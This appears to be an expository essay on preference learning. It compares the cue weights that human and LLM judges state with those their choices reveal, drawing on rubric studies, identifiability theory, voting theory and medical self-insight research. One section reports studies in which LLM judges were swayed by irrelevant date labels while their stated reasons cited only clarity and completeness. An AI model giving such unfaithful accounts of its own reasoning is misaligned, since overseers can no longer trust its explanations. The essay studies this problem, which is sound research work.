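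*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows what language models do with such rubrics. In its four-criterion example, one travel answer names two options and mentions cost, while the other picks one option and is brief. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, it loses by the same margin. The rubric allows either set of weights, so it doesn't determine a winner.

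In their main test, Pan and colleagues told models which response was better on each of five criteria. They instructed the models to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and they banned majority voting. Six models with no reasoning step handled all the clear cases correctly. When the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Whenever a model made the same choice after the researchers swapped the order of the responses, it had chosen the response that won on more criteria, as majority voting would.

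The problem almost disappeared in models that reason before answering, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgments. This considerably weakens the objection for newer models, at least when someone else has already scored the criteria. Reasoning models did worse with real responses, where they had to score the criteria themselves. Pan and colleagues chose pairs on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, and gave four reasoning models an explicit rule. The best of them, GPT-6.1-sol, still named a winner in 16 of 45 cases, perhaps because it did not identify a conflict where the raters did.

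Even the numbering of a rubric can affect a model's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors* (2026) describes an experiment that reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels and then converted the scores back to the original scale. If only the meaning of each level mattered, this would make no difference. In all 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the converted scores matched the model's original scores no better than a repeat of the original test did, and the change affected every model to some degree.

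### Irrelevant labels

A language model can depart from the criteria it was given without its explanation showing this. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested models by adding invented labels to 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt asked for the better response, "considering correctness and clarity", with a brief reason. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72 per cent of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42 per cent of the time with the labels swapped. The reasons given by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash never mentioned a label and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

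*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covered six models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Swapping the dates on stories changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story by 71 percentage points, but the dates never appeared in its explanations. Gender and ethnicity had little effect on any model. On average, the labels appeared in 10 per cent of the models' explanations for factual answers and 2 per cent of those for stories.

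Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B were exceptions with factual answers. They mentioned the dates 46 and 57 per cent of the time, respectively, though swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. Mentioning the dates evidently didn't make these models less biased, but it would have let someone notice the bias.

Some of the labels are arguably relevant, because a factual answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date and a model asked to consider correctness could reasonably take that into account. This argument is weaker for stories, and it doesn't explain why the models left the dates out of their reasons. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better. Still, these models described how they weighed different factors as poorly as many human experts have.

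### Reweighting and auditing

Defenders of stated criteria can reply that a language model only has to compare the responses on each cue. An equation can then combine the comparisons using whatever weights people have agreed on, so the weights are correct by construction and anyone can inspect them.

Cao and colleagues tested whether an equation could impose a chosen set of weights. They kept each model's cue comparisons but replaced its own weighting with weights fitted to recorded preferences, which raised average agreement with those preferences from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent. Without one dataset, in which the correct answer was always the plainer one, the gain fell from 5.5 to 4.0 points. Using only the six cues from the rubric, the equation beat the rubric on three of the four models and practically tied on the fourth. These results suggest that an equation can impose chosen weights, but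 they don't show that judges' stated weights are the ones to choose, because the weights tested came from recorded preferences.

The equation also depends on the cue comparisons, which are least reliable for factual accuracy, the cue that matters most. When two models chose different winners, they agreed on 86 per cent of cue comparisons on average, but on only 64 per cent of those about factual accuracy. A bias can also enter through a cue. If a model thinks an answer is more accurate because it is labelled 2025, an equation that gives accuracy a large weight will pass the bias on, and the bias won't be visible in the weights.

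People also disagree about how well a response meets each criterion. Pan and colleagues took human ratings of responses on several criteria and selected pairs in which one response scored better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Raters preferred the lower-scoring response only 0.6 per cent of the time when the pairs were selected using their own scores, but 28.8 per cent of the time when they were selected using the average of other raters' scores. Either people understand the criteria differently, or they adjust their scores to fit a choice they have already made. In both cases, much of the disagreement would remain even if people agreed on how to weight the criteria.

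Audits can catch some of these problems. *PReMISE* (2026) describes a framework for testing the scores a language model produces under a rubric, editing the rubric where it fails, and testing again. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), researchers fixed the interpretation of each criterion in advance and required evidence from the text. This brought models' scores closer to human scores in most settings, and the scores changed less when the researchers reworded or reordered the rubric.

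An audit still needs something to check the rubric against, often human choices. PReMISE can also derive new criteria from preference data. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) extracts rubrics from existing reward models, which may have absorbed biases such as sycophancy. Criteria from either source could include influences that judges would disown. Criteria that people write themselves may leave something out, and *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion missing from its rubric.

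Hitzig and colleagues' results show how hard it is to tell whether a rubric that conflicts with people's choices is incomplete or usefully corrects them. The team scored new answers using participants' criteria, and people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 per cent of the time. Some of the misses must reflect differences between people, since the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. In the others, the criteria may have omitted something people valued, or people may have chosen an answer for reasons they would reject. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so they would have to show participants where their choices and criteria conflict and ask which they want to change.

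## The view that reward models recover neither

A reward model could predict most of its judges' choices without learning the cue weights that any judge states or the weights that any judge's choices reveal. The arguments for this come from psychology, research on inferring preferences from behaviour, and voting theory. They support different conclusions, and some of the results have no bearing on cue weights.

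### Prediction without description

When policy capturing was new, Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, warned that even an equation that predicted every one of a clinician's judgments would not show how the clinician had reached them. His example has two cues, X and Y, and two equations:

judgment = X + Y

judgment = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so the two equations give the same answers, but a person following the second would do different arithmetic. Hoffman thought it no more reasonable to conclude that a judge was using one equation than the other.

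Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so a chemist who determines only their composition can't tell them apart. In his analogy, a captured policy is like the chemical formula, which is correct but doesn't specify the crystal structure.

One judge Hoffman discusses was a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scales. The psychologist reported looking for an overall pattern, in which some scales counted only in pairs and scores near the average counted for little. Hoffman built an equation to match this description and used regression to choose the weights. Its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while an ordinary weighted sum's correlated 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.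 His own argument is a reason for caution, because a weighted sum can imitate a more complicated rule, as it did in the ellipse experiment Dawes described.

The usual reply is that weights can be meaningful even if nobody knows the process. Both of Hoffman's equations imply that raising X by one raises the judgment by one. A developer who wants to know how much length improves a rating doesn't need to know what went on in the judge's head. Hoffman agreed that weights could describe the relative importance of cues, and he worked out an index for the purpose:

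relative weight = β × r / R²

Here β is the cue's standardised regression weight, r is its correlation with the judgments, and R is the multiple correlation for all the cues. He needed the index because regression weights alone can mislead. Suppose one cue correlates 0.40 with the judgments, and another doesn't correlate with them at all but correlates 0.71 with the first cue. Regression gives them weights of 0.80 and −0.57. The second cue would get that weight even if the judge had never seen it, because it corrects the first cue in the equation, but its relative weight is zero. A reward model could likewise predict choices better by relying on a feature that no judge had noticed.

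The reply holds as long as the rival equations agree on every case that matters. Hoffman's two equations agree only when X + Y is zero or more. If the sum is −3, the first gives −3 and the second gives 3. A researcher whose cases all had positive sums would find that both equations fit perfectly and would see no sign that they disagree elsewhere. This is a minor worry for a clinician whose future patients resemble past ones, but a more serious one for a reward model, because training changes the responses it has to score.

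### Behaviour and values

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what someone wants from what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as two parts. A reward function R represents how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner p turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both parts.

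Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. A judge who always picks the longer answer may therefore like long answers, or may like short ones and be very bad at choosing them.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an explanation, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit:

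- The person values nothing and just behaves as observed.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person values doing anything else, and always fails.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from one with the values reversed. Reversing the sign of everything the person values, and having the planner reverse it back, adds almost nothing to the program. So "prefers accurate answers and usually picks them" is about as simple as "prefers inaccurate answers and usually fails to pick them".

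Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to specify which human tendencies are biases. Their support for this is weaker, because a very complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, as the true laws of physics might be for the events they govern. But the mirror-image problem doesn't depend on the conjecture.

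People nevertheless attribute values and mistakes to one another, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that can't be learned from observation alone. Reward-model training also relies on such an assumption. The Bradley-Terry formula treats judges as more likely to choose the response they value more, which rules out a judge who always chooses the one they value less. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that real human data differ observably from data simulated under such standard assumptions, so the assumptions are at best approximately true.

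This result is less damaging to the revealed-weights view than it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so the observer could calculate every revealed weight but couldn't tell which weights reflect values and which reflect mistakes. For example, no number of thumbs-up ratings could show whether ChatGPT's users valued flattery or were misled by it.

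Judges' stated criteria could supply the missing assumption. If a judge says that length shouldn't count, for example, we can treat any effect of length on their judgments as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that stated criteria would be enough, citing evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

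### Differences that comparisons cannot detect

A narrower question is what would remain unknown if judges actually chose as the Bradley-Terry formula says and researchers had unlimited comparisons. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) answers it for sequences of actions, and the results are simpler for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt.

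One undetectable difference is a constant added to the scores, because the formula uses only the gaps between them. In the setting that Skalse and colleagues study, judges can compare sequences with different starting points, so the constant is undetectable only if it is the same for every sequence. Chatbot judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant.

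Adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't affect the weight of any cue that differs between responses. If a response's score is 2 × accuracy + 1 × brevity + c, where c is the prompt's constant, accuracy has twice the weight of brevity for any value of c. But because c cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, comparisons can't reveal the weight of a feature of the prompt itself, such as whether the question is medical. The constant can also bias attempts to capture a reward model's policy. If prompts with high constants happen to attract long responses, a regression across prompts will give length a weight it doesn't have. Comparing scores only within each prompt avoids this problem.

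Judges who never make mistakes would leave more undetermined than judges who do. Their choices show which response is better but not by how much, so multiplying every score by ten would not change their choices. When judges err as the formula assumes, the error rate reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues assume the amount of error is known. If it isn't, a judge with weights twice as large looks the same as one who errs half as much. In both cases, the ratios between one judge's weights can still be determined, and these are usually what matters for cue weights.

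When choices are error-free, other distortions that preserve the order of the scores, such as cubing them, can also go unnoticed. After cubing, one unit of accuracy is still worth two of brevity, but the effect of accuracy on the score now depends on how good the response already is. A researcher could mistake this dependence for an interaction between cues.

A bigger problem is that comparisons don't constrain the scores for responses that never occur or, in practice, for kinds of response that nobody has compared. If no two responses in the data differ in tone, the judges' choices are compatible with any weight for tone, and the reward model's weight depends on the training method. Cues that always vary together cause a related problem.

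These theorems give limited support to the view that reward models recover neither set of weights. A reward model can recover the ratios between cue weights if it has enough varied comparisons and the judges fit the formula. But Skalse and colleagues accept that real judges are unlikely to meet these demanding conditions exactly.

Economists have long dealt with similar gaps by adding assumptions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of serialised fiction readers in which the researchers set the value of stopping at zero and measured everything else against it. A chatbot developer could similarly give a refusal the same score for every prompt. That would fix the constants, but the developer would also be assuming that refusing to give a recipe is as good a response as refusing to help with a crime.

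Rawat and Rust also report that inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Evidently, a reward function can be useful even when other reward functions also fit the data.

### Pooling judges who disagree

A reward model trained on everyone's choices would at best have the group's weights, even if researchers could recover each judge's weights separately. Research connecting reward models to voting shows how far the group's weights can be from those of its members.

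Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, instructions or momentary lapses. They prove that a reward model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in every voter's ranking. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score.

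Suppose 60 per cent of judges rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. The averages are:

- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

The group's order is B, A, C, although 60 per cent of the judges prefer A to B. No judge ranks the three in that order.

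A reward model gives the same result because Bradley-Terry training matches each response's average rate of winning. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. B wins 40 per cent against A and all of them against C, an average of 70 per cent, so it must score higher than A. Setting A's score at 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, which lead to these predictions:

| Comparison | Judges who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
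|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

The model would have put A first if the data had contained no comparisons with C, a response that nobody ranks at the top.

B is still a defensible choice, since every judge places it first or second. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), one of the known weaknesses of Borda count is that it can fail to pick an option that beats all the others head to head, as A does here. The paper also notes that the analogy with voting is imperfect, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot has a vast number of possible outputs and the model changes as developers collect data.

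Judges can also manipulate a Borda count. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, A would win with an average of 1.2, against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. The supporters' recorded choices would misrepresent their own weights as well as the group's.

Pooling is harmless under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks responses by their average value to the judges if the hidden differences add the same kind of independent random variation to every response. Judges who weigh cues differently don't meet this condition, because their disagreements depend on what the responses are like. More generally, no method can always recover average values from comparisons, because comparisons don't record how strongly each person feels. In the researchers' hypothetical example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot have high incomes and would rather not read about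 Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to say less about the grants, even though the minority loses far more from this than the majority gains.

They also tested pooling on a dataset released by Anthropic, in which half the comparisons reflected which response was more helpful and honest and half reflected which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then had them score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher for 52 per cent of the prompts, and the one trained on harmlessness did so for 4 per cent. The combined model did so for 25 per cent, so its scores matched neither set of instructions.

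### When everyone agrees and the model does not

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed cues, pooling judgments can lead the standard training method to score B above A even though every judge prefers A.

Their construction starts with two groups and two cues, which could be length and number of examples. The larger group values both equally. The smaller group dislikes length and ignores examples. Everyone ranks three responses:

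| Response | Length | Examples | Larger group's rank | Smaller group's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The majority prefers A to B by the same margin as it prefers B to C, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. Length alone can produce that spacing, so training gives length a positive weight and examples a weight of zero. Neither group has those weights, and they aren't an average of the two groups' weights. If a new response is slightly shorter than C and has rather more examples, both groups prefer it to C, but the reward model scores it lower because it is shorter. Ge and colleagues showed that the same failure can occur with pairs in the training data.

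A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found counterexamples for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width. In their explanation, disagreement between judges limits how large the weights can grow, and frequent or large differences between responses take up most of that limited weight. A rare, small difference can then get too little weight, even if all the judges agree on it.

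These proofs show that the failure can happen, but not that it is common. Hollender and Kraiczy also proved that, under certain assumptions, a weighted sum avoids it if the compared responses differ equally often in every direction and by the same amount. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing which pairs judges compare. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a training algorithm that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard method does.

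### Conditioning on the person or the context

The natural reply to all the arguments about pooling is to stop hiding the context. Policy-capturing researchers at Lackland did something similar in the early 1960s. Contributors to the Brunswik Society's discussion recall that the researchers' technique, called JAN, first captured each judge's policy as an equation, then grouped judges with similar equations to find out how many different policies there were. The technique requires many judgments from each judge and a record of who made them.

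Reward models can take context as an extra input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give the example of someone asking why the sky is blue. The better answer depends on whether the person wants a scientific explanation or one for a five-year-old. The choice is easy if the model's input specifies which, and much of the remaining difficulty lies in inferring the context.

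To test this, they had GPT-4 Turbo generate over 20,000 examples in which each preference reverses under a different context, so that a model without the context can do no better than chance. A reward model with 7 billion parameters chose correctly 51 per cent of the time without the context and 87 per cent with it. After training on such examples, it reached 98.5 per cent. The researchers had deliberately made the right choice easy to see given the context. On a dataset by other researchers, the trained model was right 79 per cent of the time.

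They also found that 16 to 32 choices were enough to infer a useful profile of a user. This considerably weakens the argument from pooling, though predicting a person's choices from a profile is not the same as estimating that person's cue weights.

When nobody has recorded the context, a reward model can still indicate that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to give each response a range of possible scores, which is wider where judges disagree. In one version of the method, the response itself explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores on the combined Anthropic data, compared with 89 per cent on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data. In another version, ranking responses by the bottom of their range reduced the share of jailbreaks for which the model preferred the harmful response from 32 to 13 per cent, with no loss of accuracy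 on helpfulness. A developer can see from a wide range that judges disagree about a response, but not which judges disagree or which cues they weigh differently.

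## Studies in which experts misdescribed their own judgments

Researchers have tested how accurately judges in several professions describe their own judgments, usually by inferring from a judge's decisions how much weight each cue carried and then asking the judge how much each cue had mattered. Most judges had some insight, but many claimed to use more cues than they did. A reward model that learns the weights implied by a judge's decisions may therefore not learn the weights the judge would state.

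### Two stockbrokers

In *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (1968), Slovic studied two young stockbrokers. One of them, Broker A, named 11 facts about a company as the minimum he needed to make a recommendation comfortably, including its prospects for the coming year, its price-earnings ratio and the recent trend in trading volume. Slovic gave each fact two possible values, such as a high or low dividend yield, and combined them into 128 invented companies. Over three weeks, the brokers rated each company on a scale from a strong recommendation not to buy to a strong recommendation to buy. Each broker then divided 100 points among the facts according to how much he thought each had influenced his ratings.

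Slovic measured a fact's revealed weight by how far the broker's average rating moved when the fact changed, plus any significant interactions, in which the effect of one fact depended on another. Broker A's stated weights were extremely close to his revealed ones, while Broker B's were less accurate. The brokers also described their general approaches correctly. Broker A called himself a technical analyst, one who relies on charts of price and volume, and his ratings depended on the charts more than Broker B's did. But the two had thought of themselves as quite similar, and their ratings of the same companies had a correlation of only 0.32.

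Broker A's good result depended on which index was used. Prospects for the coming year moved his average rating by 2.17 points and the past year's performance moved it by 0.43, a ratio of five to one. The ratio of their shares of the variance in his ratings was about 26 to one, because variance depends on the square of an effect. Both brokers' stated weights were far from this second index. Slovic preferred the first index because he thought experts ought to have some insight, but that assumes part of what such a study is meant to test.

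Two brokers with about three years' experience each can't show whether insight changes with experience. *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* (Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, 1972) presents a further experiment, but only as an illustration of the method, because its sample and cases were limited. There is some reason to expect experienced judges to have less insight. Harries (1995) notes in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* that judgments can become automatic with practice, and that people can say little about how they do things automatically. Researchers mostly study experienced judges, because novices may have no settled policy to capture. Their results may therefore overstate how badly someone who has just started labelling chatbot answers would describe their own criteria, although a beginner's choices may also be too inconsistent for any description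 to fit them well.

### Overstating the minor cues

In 1971 Slovic and Lichtenstein pointed out that judges tend to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate the importance of the few that dominate. When a judge divides 100 points among the cues, these are the same mistake, because any extra points given to minor cues have to come from the major ones.

Harries describes a 1970 study in which students were given four cues for assessing nations. Ninety-eight per cent reported using all four, but 26 per cent actually did.

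Harries found a similar pattern among 34 British general practitioners, who judged how likely they were to prescribe drugs to prevent migraine. Each invented patient was described by 13 cues. Afterwards the doctors rated the influence of each cue from 0 to 10. On average, they gave the frequency of attacks 9.2 and the duration of attacks 6.8, as if frequency mattered about a third more. The average weights inferred from their judgments were 0.67 for frequency and 0.10 for duration, a nearly sevenfold difference. The doctors correctly identified the most important cue but underestimated how much it dominated their judgments.

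One possible explanation is that people know the order of importance but can't put numbers on it. Harries checked this by comparing only the ranks of the stated and revealed weights. The average rank correlation was 0.64 for the migraine task and 0.59 for a similar task about cholesterol. These doctors evidently knew something about the order but got some of it wrong.

### General practitioners and cholesterol

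*General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) describes the cholesterol task in more detail. GPs in and around Plymouth, England, had to decide when to prescribe drugs that lower cholesterol. These drugs reduce the risk of heart disease but may have side effects and cost money for years, so a doctor has to consider how much risk the patient faces from other causes.

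Thirty-five GPs each saw 130 invented patients described by 13 cues, and clicked on a line from 0 to 100 per cent to show how likely they were to prescribe. The instructions said that the patients had already received the usual advice about diet and smoking. The researchers generated the cues so that no two correlated by as much as 0.20, so correlated cues are unlikely to explain the findings. After the last patient, an interviewer asked the doctor which way each cue had affected the decisions, and how strongly, on a scale from 0 to 10.

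The table shows the results for seven of the cues. A detectable influence is a statistically significant regression weight in either direction.

| Cue | Doctors who said it influenced them (of 34) | Doctors it detectably influenced (of 33) | Median stated weight | Average revealed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 | 9.0 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 31 | 22 | 7.0 | 0.15 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
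| High blood pressure | 32 | 8 | 6.0 | 0.06 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 | 6.0 | 0.09 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 | 6.0 | 0.17 |
| Smoking | 30 | 14 | −3.5 | −0.09 |

Across all 13 cues, the average doctor claimed to have used about ten and had detectable weights for about four.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. With 130 patients and judgments this variable, a cue needed a weight of roughly 0.14 to be detectable, so some doctors probably made slight use of cues that appear to have had no influence. The average weights are a better guide. The doctors rated family history at 7 and cholesterol at 9, but the revealed weight of family history was less than a sixth that of cholesterol. They gave diabetes the same rating as family history, although diabetes influenced them more than twice as much as family history did.

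The doctors mostly erred by overestimating a cue's influence. A cue that a doctor rated low usually had little influence, but one rated high might have a large influence or almost none. Harries found the same pattern in the migraine task and in a third task, in which 12 GPs judged whether to prescribe hormone replacement therapy.

Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew that family history and high blood pressure were medically relevant but couldn't weigh so many risks at once. If so, a doctor could pass an exam on the risk factors and still ignore most of them when prescribing. The researchers recommended clear guidelines and aids for assessing risk, since lectures and textbooks might change what doctors say without changing what they prescribe.

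The doctors also disagreed openly about how smoking should affect treatment, so even perfect self-insight would not have given them a common policy. Nineteen said they were less likely to treat smokers, and 11 said they were more likely to. In their judgments, 11 were detectably less likely and 3 detectably more likely. Some doctors who held smoking against a patient thought treating cholesterol was a waste when smoking was the greater danger. Others hoped that withholding the drug would get the patient to stop smoking, or asked why they should help someone unwilling to help themselves.

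### Bail judges on paper and in court

The GPs judged invented patients, and doctors might weigh cues differently with a real patient in the room. Ebbesen and Konecni (1975) investigated this kind of difference in *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, which describes two studies of judges who set bail for people accused of serious crimes. In the first, judges set bail for fictitious defendants whose details the researchers had varied systematically. The defendant's ties to the area and whether the defendant had a criminal record seemed to influence the judges most. In the second, the researchers used regression to estimate how much different kinds of information influenced decisions in actual bail hearings. The weights in court differed from those in the simulated cases.

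This is weaker evidence of poor self-insight than it may seem, because both sets of weights were inferred from judges' decisions rather than stated by the judges. Some of the difference between them could come from the method of estimation, since the researchers chose the combinations of facts in the fictitious cases but had to accept whatever correlations existed between the facts in the court cases. Some could also come from the setting, since a judge reading a case history at leisure may apply principles that are harder to follow during a hearing.

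If the setting was responsible, the simulated decisions may have been closer to the policy the judges said they followed than to their practice. Ebbesen and Konecni later argued more directly for such a gap in *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System* (1985). From evidence on bail, sentencing and plea bargaining, they concluded that the people making these decisions believe they follow different policies from the ones that guide them. They added that the actual policies are often simple and involve only a few factors.

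*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* describes a similar result for bail decisions in two courts. A simple rule predicted the decisions better than a more complex model based on the principles of due process. Judges relied on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had already decided, and those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. As Hoffman's argument about equivalent equations shows, the rule's success at prediction doesn't prove that the judges were following it in their heads. But the result suggests that they may not have weighed the facts of each case afresh, as a defendant might expect.

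Chatbot developers face a similar problem. A labeller paid to compare two answers to a stranger's question is more like a judge reading a fictitious case, while a user who needs the answer is more like a judge in court. Even if a reward model recovered the labeller's revealed weights exactly, the same person might weigh the cues differently when using the chatbot.

### Where stated reasons come from

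In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people misreport the influences on their behaviour because they can't observe the causes of their own judgments. On their account, people asked for a reason infer one from general theories about what would plausibly cause such a judgment, much as they would to explain someone else's. They may have better information about themselves than about other people, such as what they were looking at, but they still have to infer how it affected them.

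People's reasons will then be correct when their theories happen to be correct. When the theories are wrong, people will cite plausible influences that had no effect and overlook implausible ones that did. Harries reports that Nisbett and Wilson found both errors in their own experiments.

Nisbett and Wilson's account fits the GP results. Doctors learn much the same theory of heart disease, so on that account they should overrate the same cues. In all three of Harries's tasks, the gap between stated and revealed weights did vary far more from cue to cue than from doctor to doctor.

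Doctors with a shared theory should also agree more in their stated weights than in their revealed ones. Harries tested this by predicting each doctor's judgments from each set of weights and measuring agreement between doctors on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). For the cholesterol task, agreement was 0.62 using stated weights and 0.46 using revealed weights. For hormone replacement therapy, it was 0.63 and 0.53. For migraine, the two were nearly equal, at 0.75 and 0.76, perhaps because nearly every doctor's judgments depended so heavily on the frequency of attacks. Estimation error in the revealed weights would also reduce agreement somewhat, even if the doctors' policies were the same.

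But shared theories can't be the whole explanation. Harries cites a 1989 study by Reilly and Doherty in which 40 students assessed jobs described by 19 cues. The students' ratings of the cues correlated 0.20 on average with their revealed weights when given before the task, and 0.44 when given afterwards. If the students had only been reciting a general theory, making the judgments should not have changed their answers, so they had apparently learned something from observing their own choices.

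Doctors' ratings of how much each cue influenced them may reflect which cues they looked at. Harries and colleagues tested this idea in a later experiment with 30 GPs, reported in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000). The computer hid the information about each patient, and the doctors chose what to reveal before deciding whether to prescribe. The pattern of cues they looked at resembled their ratings of the cues' influence but differed from the pattern of cues that had affected their decisions. A doctor who always checks family history may remember checking it and conclude that it mattered.

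This explanation is compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's. A doctor's theory of heart disease could determine which cues the doctor checks, and the checking could then make the theory look like an accurate description. Harries found support for both explanations. Some doctors may also have misunderstood the question and rated how important a cue was to the patient's health, not how much it had affected their decision, so their inaccurate answers may not reflect poor self-knowledge.

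Nisbett and Wilson's account implies that when people who label chatbot answers prefer the longer of two answers, they will say it was more accurate or more complete, because those are good reasons to prefer an answer and length is not. It also implies that labellers' explanations will agree with one another more than their choices do, and will resemble the labelling guidelines, which give labellers a theory of what should matter before they start. A developer who derives a rubric from the explanations may recover the guidelines and mistake them for evidence of how people choose.

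If attention also shapes what people report, labellers should overstate how much whatever they spent time checking influenced their choice. A labeller who looked up three facts and found that both answers had them right might still say that accuracy decided the choice, although it could not have.

The GP studies can't test the most worrying of these predictions. Most of their 13 cues were ones a doctor could mention without embarrassment, and the doctors' main error was to claim influences that were weak or absent. Developers worry more that a labeller will fail to report a strong influence, such as length or flattery. Doctors who rated a cue's influence as low were usually right, but labellers might not be right about a cue they would rather not admit to using or had never thought of as a cue.

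### The size of the gap

One of the two common measures of the gap is the correlation between a judge's stated and revealed weights, which can mislead for the reasons John and Edwards gave. In the studies that Harries collected, the average correlation ranged from 0.20, for the students who rated job cues in advance, to about 0.73. The GPs' averages in the three tasks were near the top of this range, between 0.66 and 0.69. Harries also mentions a study with averages between 0.76 and 0.86, so a large gap isn't inevitable.

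The other way is to measure how much of the variance in a judge's judgments each set of weights explains. Harries reports these figures for the GPs and for the judges in two earlier studies. In a 1975 study, Cook and Stewart asked faculty members and graduate students to assess applications for financial aid and for graduate school, and collected stated weights by seven methods. In 1986, Kirwan and colleagues reported on 89 doctors who assessed patients with rheumatoid arthritis.

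| Task | Cues | Variance explained by stated weights | Variance explained by revealed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial aid applications | 3 | 72–76% | 79–83% |
| Graduate school applications | 7 | 49–58% | 67–76% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 10 | 39% | 73% |
| Migraine drugs | 13 | 36% | 64% |
| Hormone replacement therapy | 13 | 27% | 47% |
| Cholesterol drugs | 13 | 21% | 42% |

Stated weights explained less variance than revealed weights in every task. With three cues they explained about nine-tenths as much, and with ten or more only a little over half as much. The ranges for Cook and Stewart's two tasks are narrow, which suggests that how they asked for the weights made little difference.

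Part of the gap is an artefact, because regression fits the weights to the judgments, including some of their noise. With 130 cases, 13 cues unrelated to the judgments would still explain about 10 per cent of the variance by chance. Correcting for this reduces the 42 per cent in the cholesterol task to roughly 35, still well above 21. Harries also cites studies that compared both sets of weights on new cases, as the Bowling Green pay study did, and the revealed weights still predicted better.

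For 49 of the 89 doctors in the arthritis study, an equation that gave all ten cues equal weight fitted the doctor's judgments better than one that used the weights the doctor had stated. In the other studies that Harries describes, stated weights generally did better than equal ones, so the arthritis result is probably unusual.

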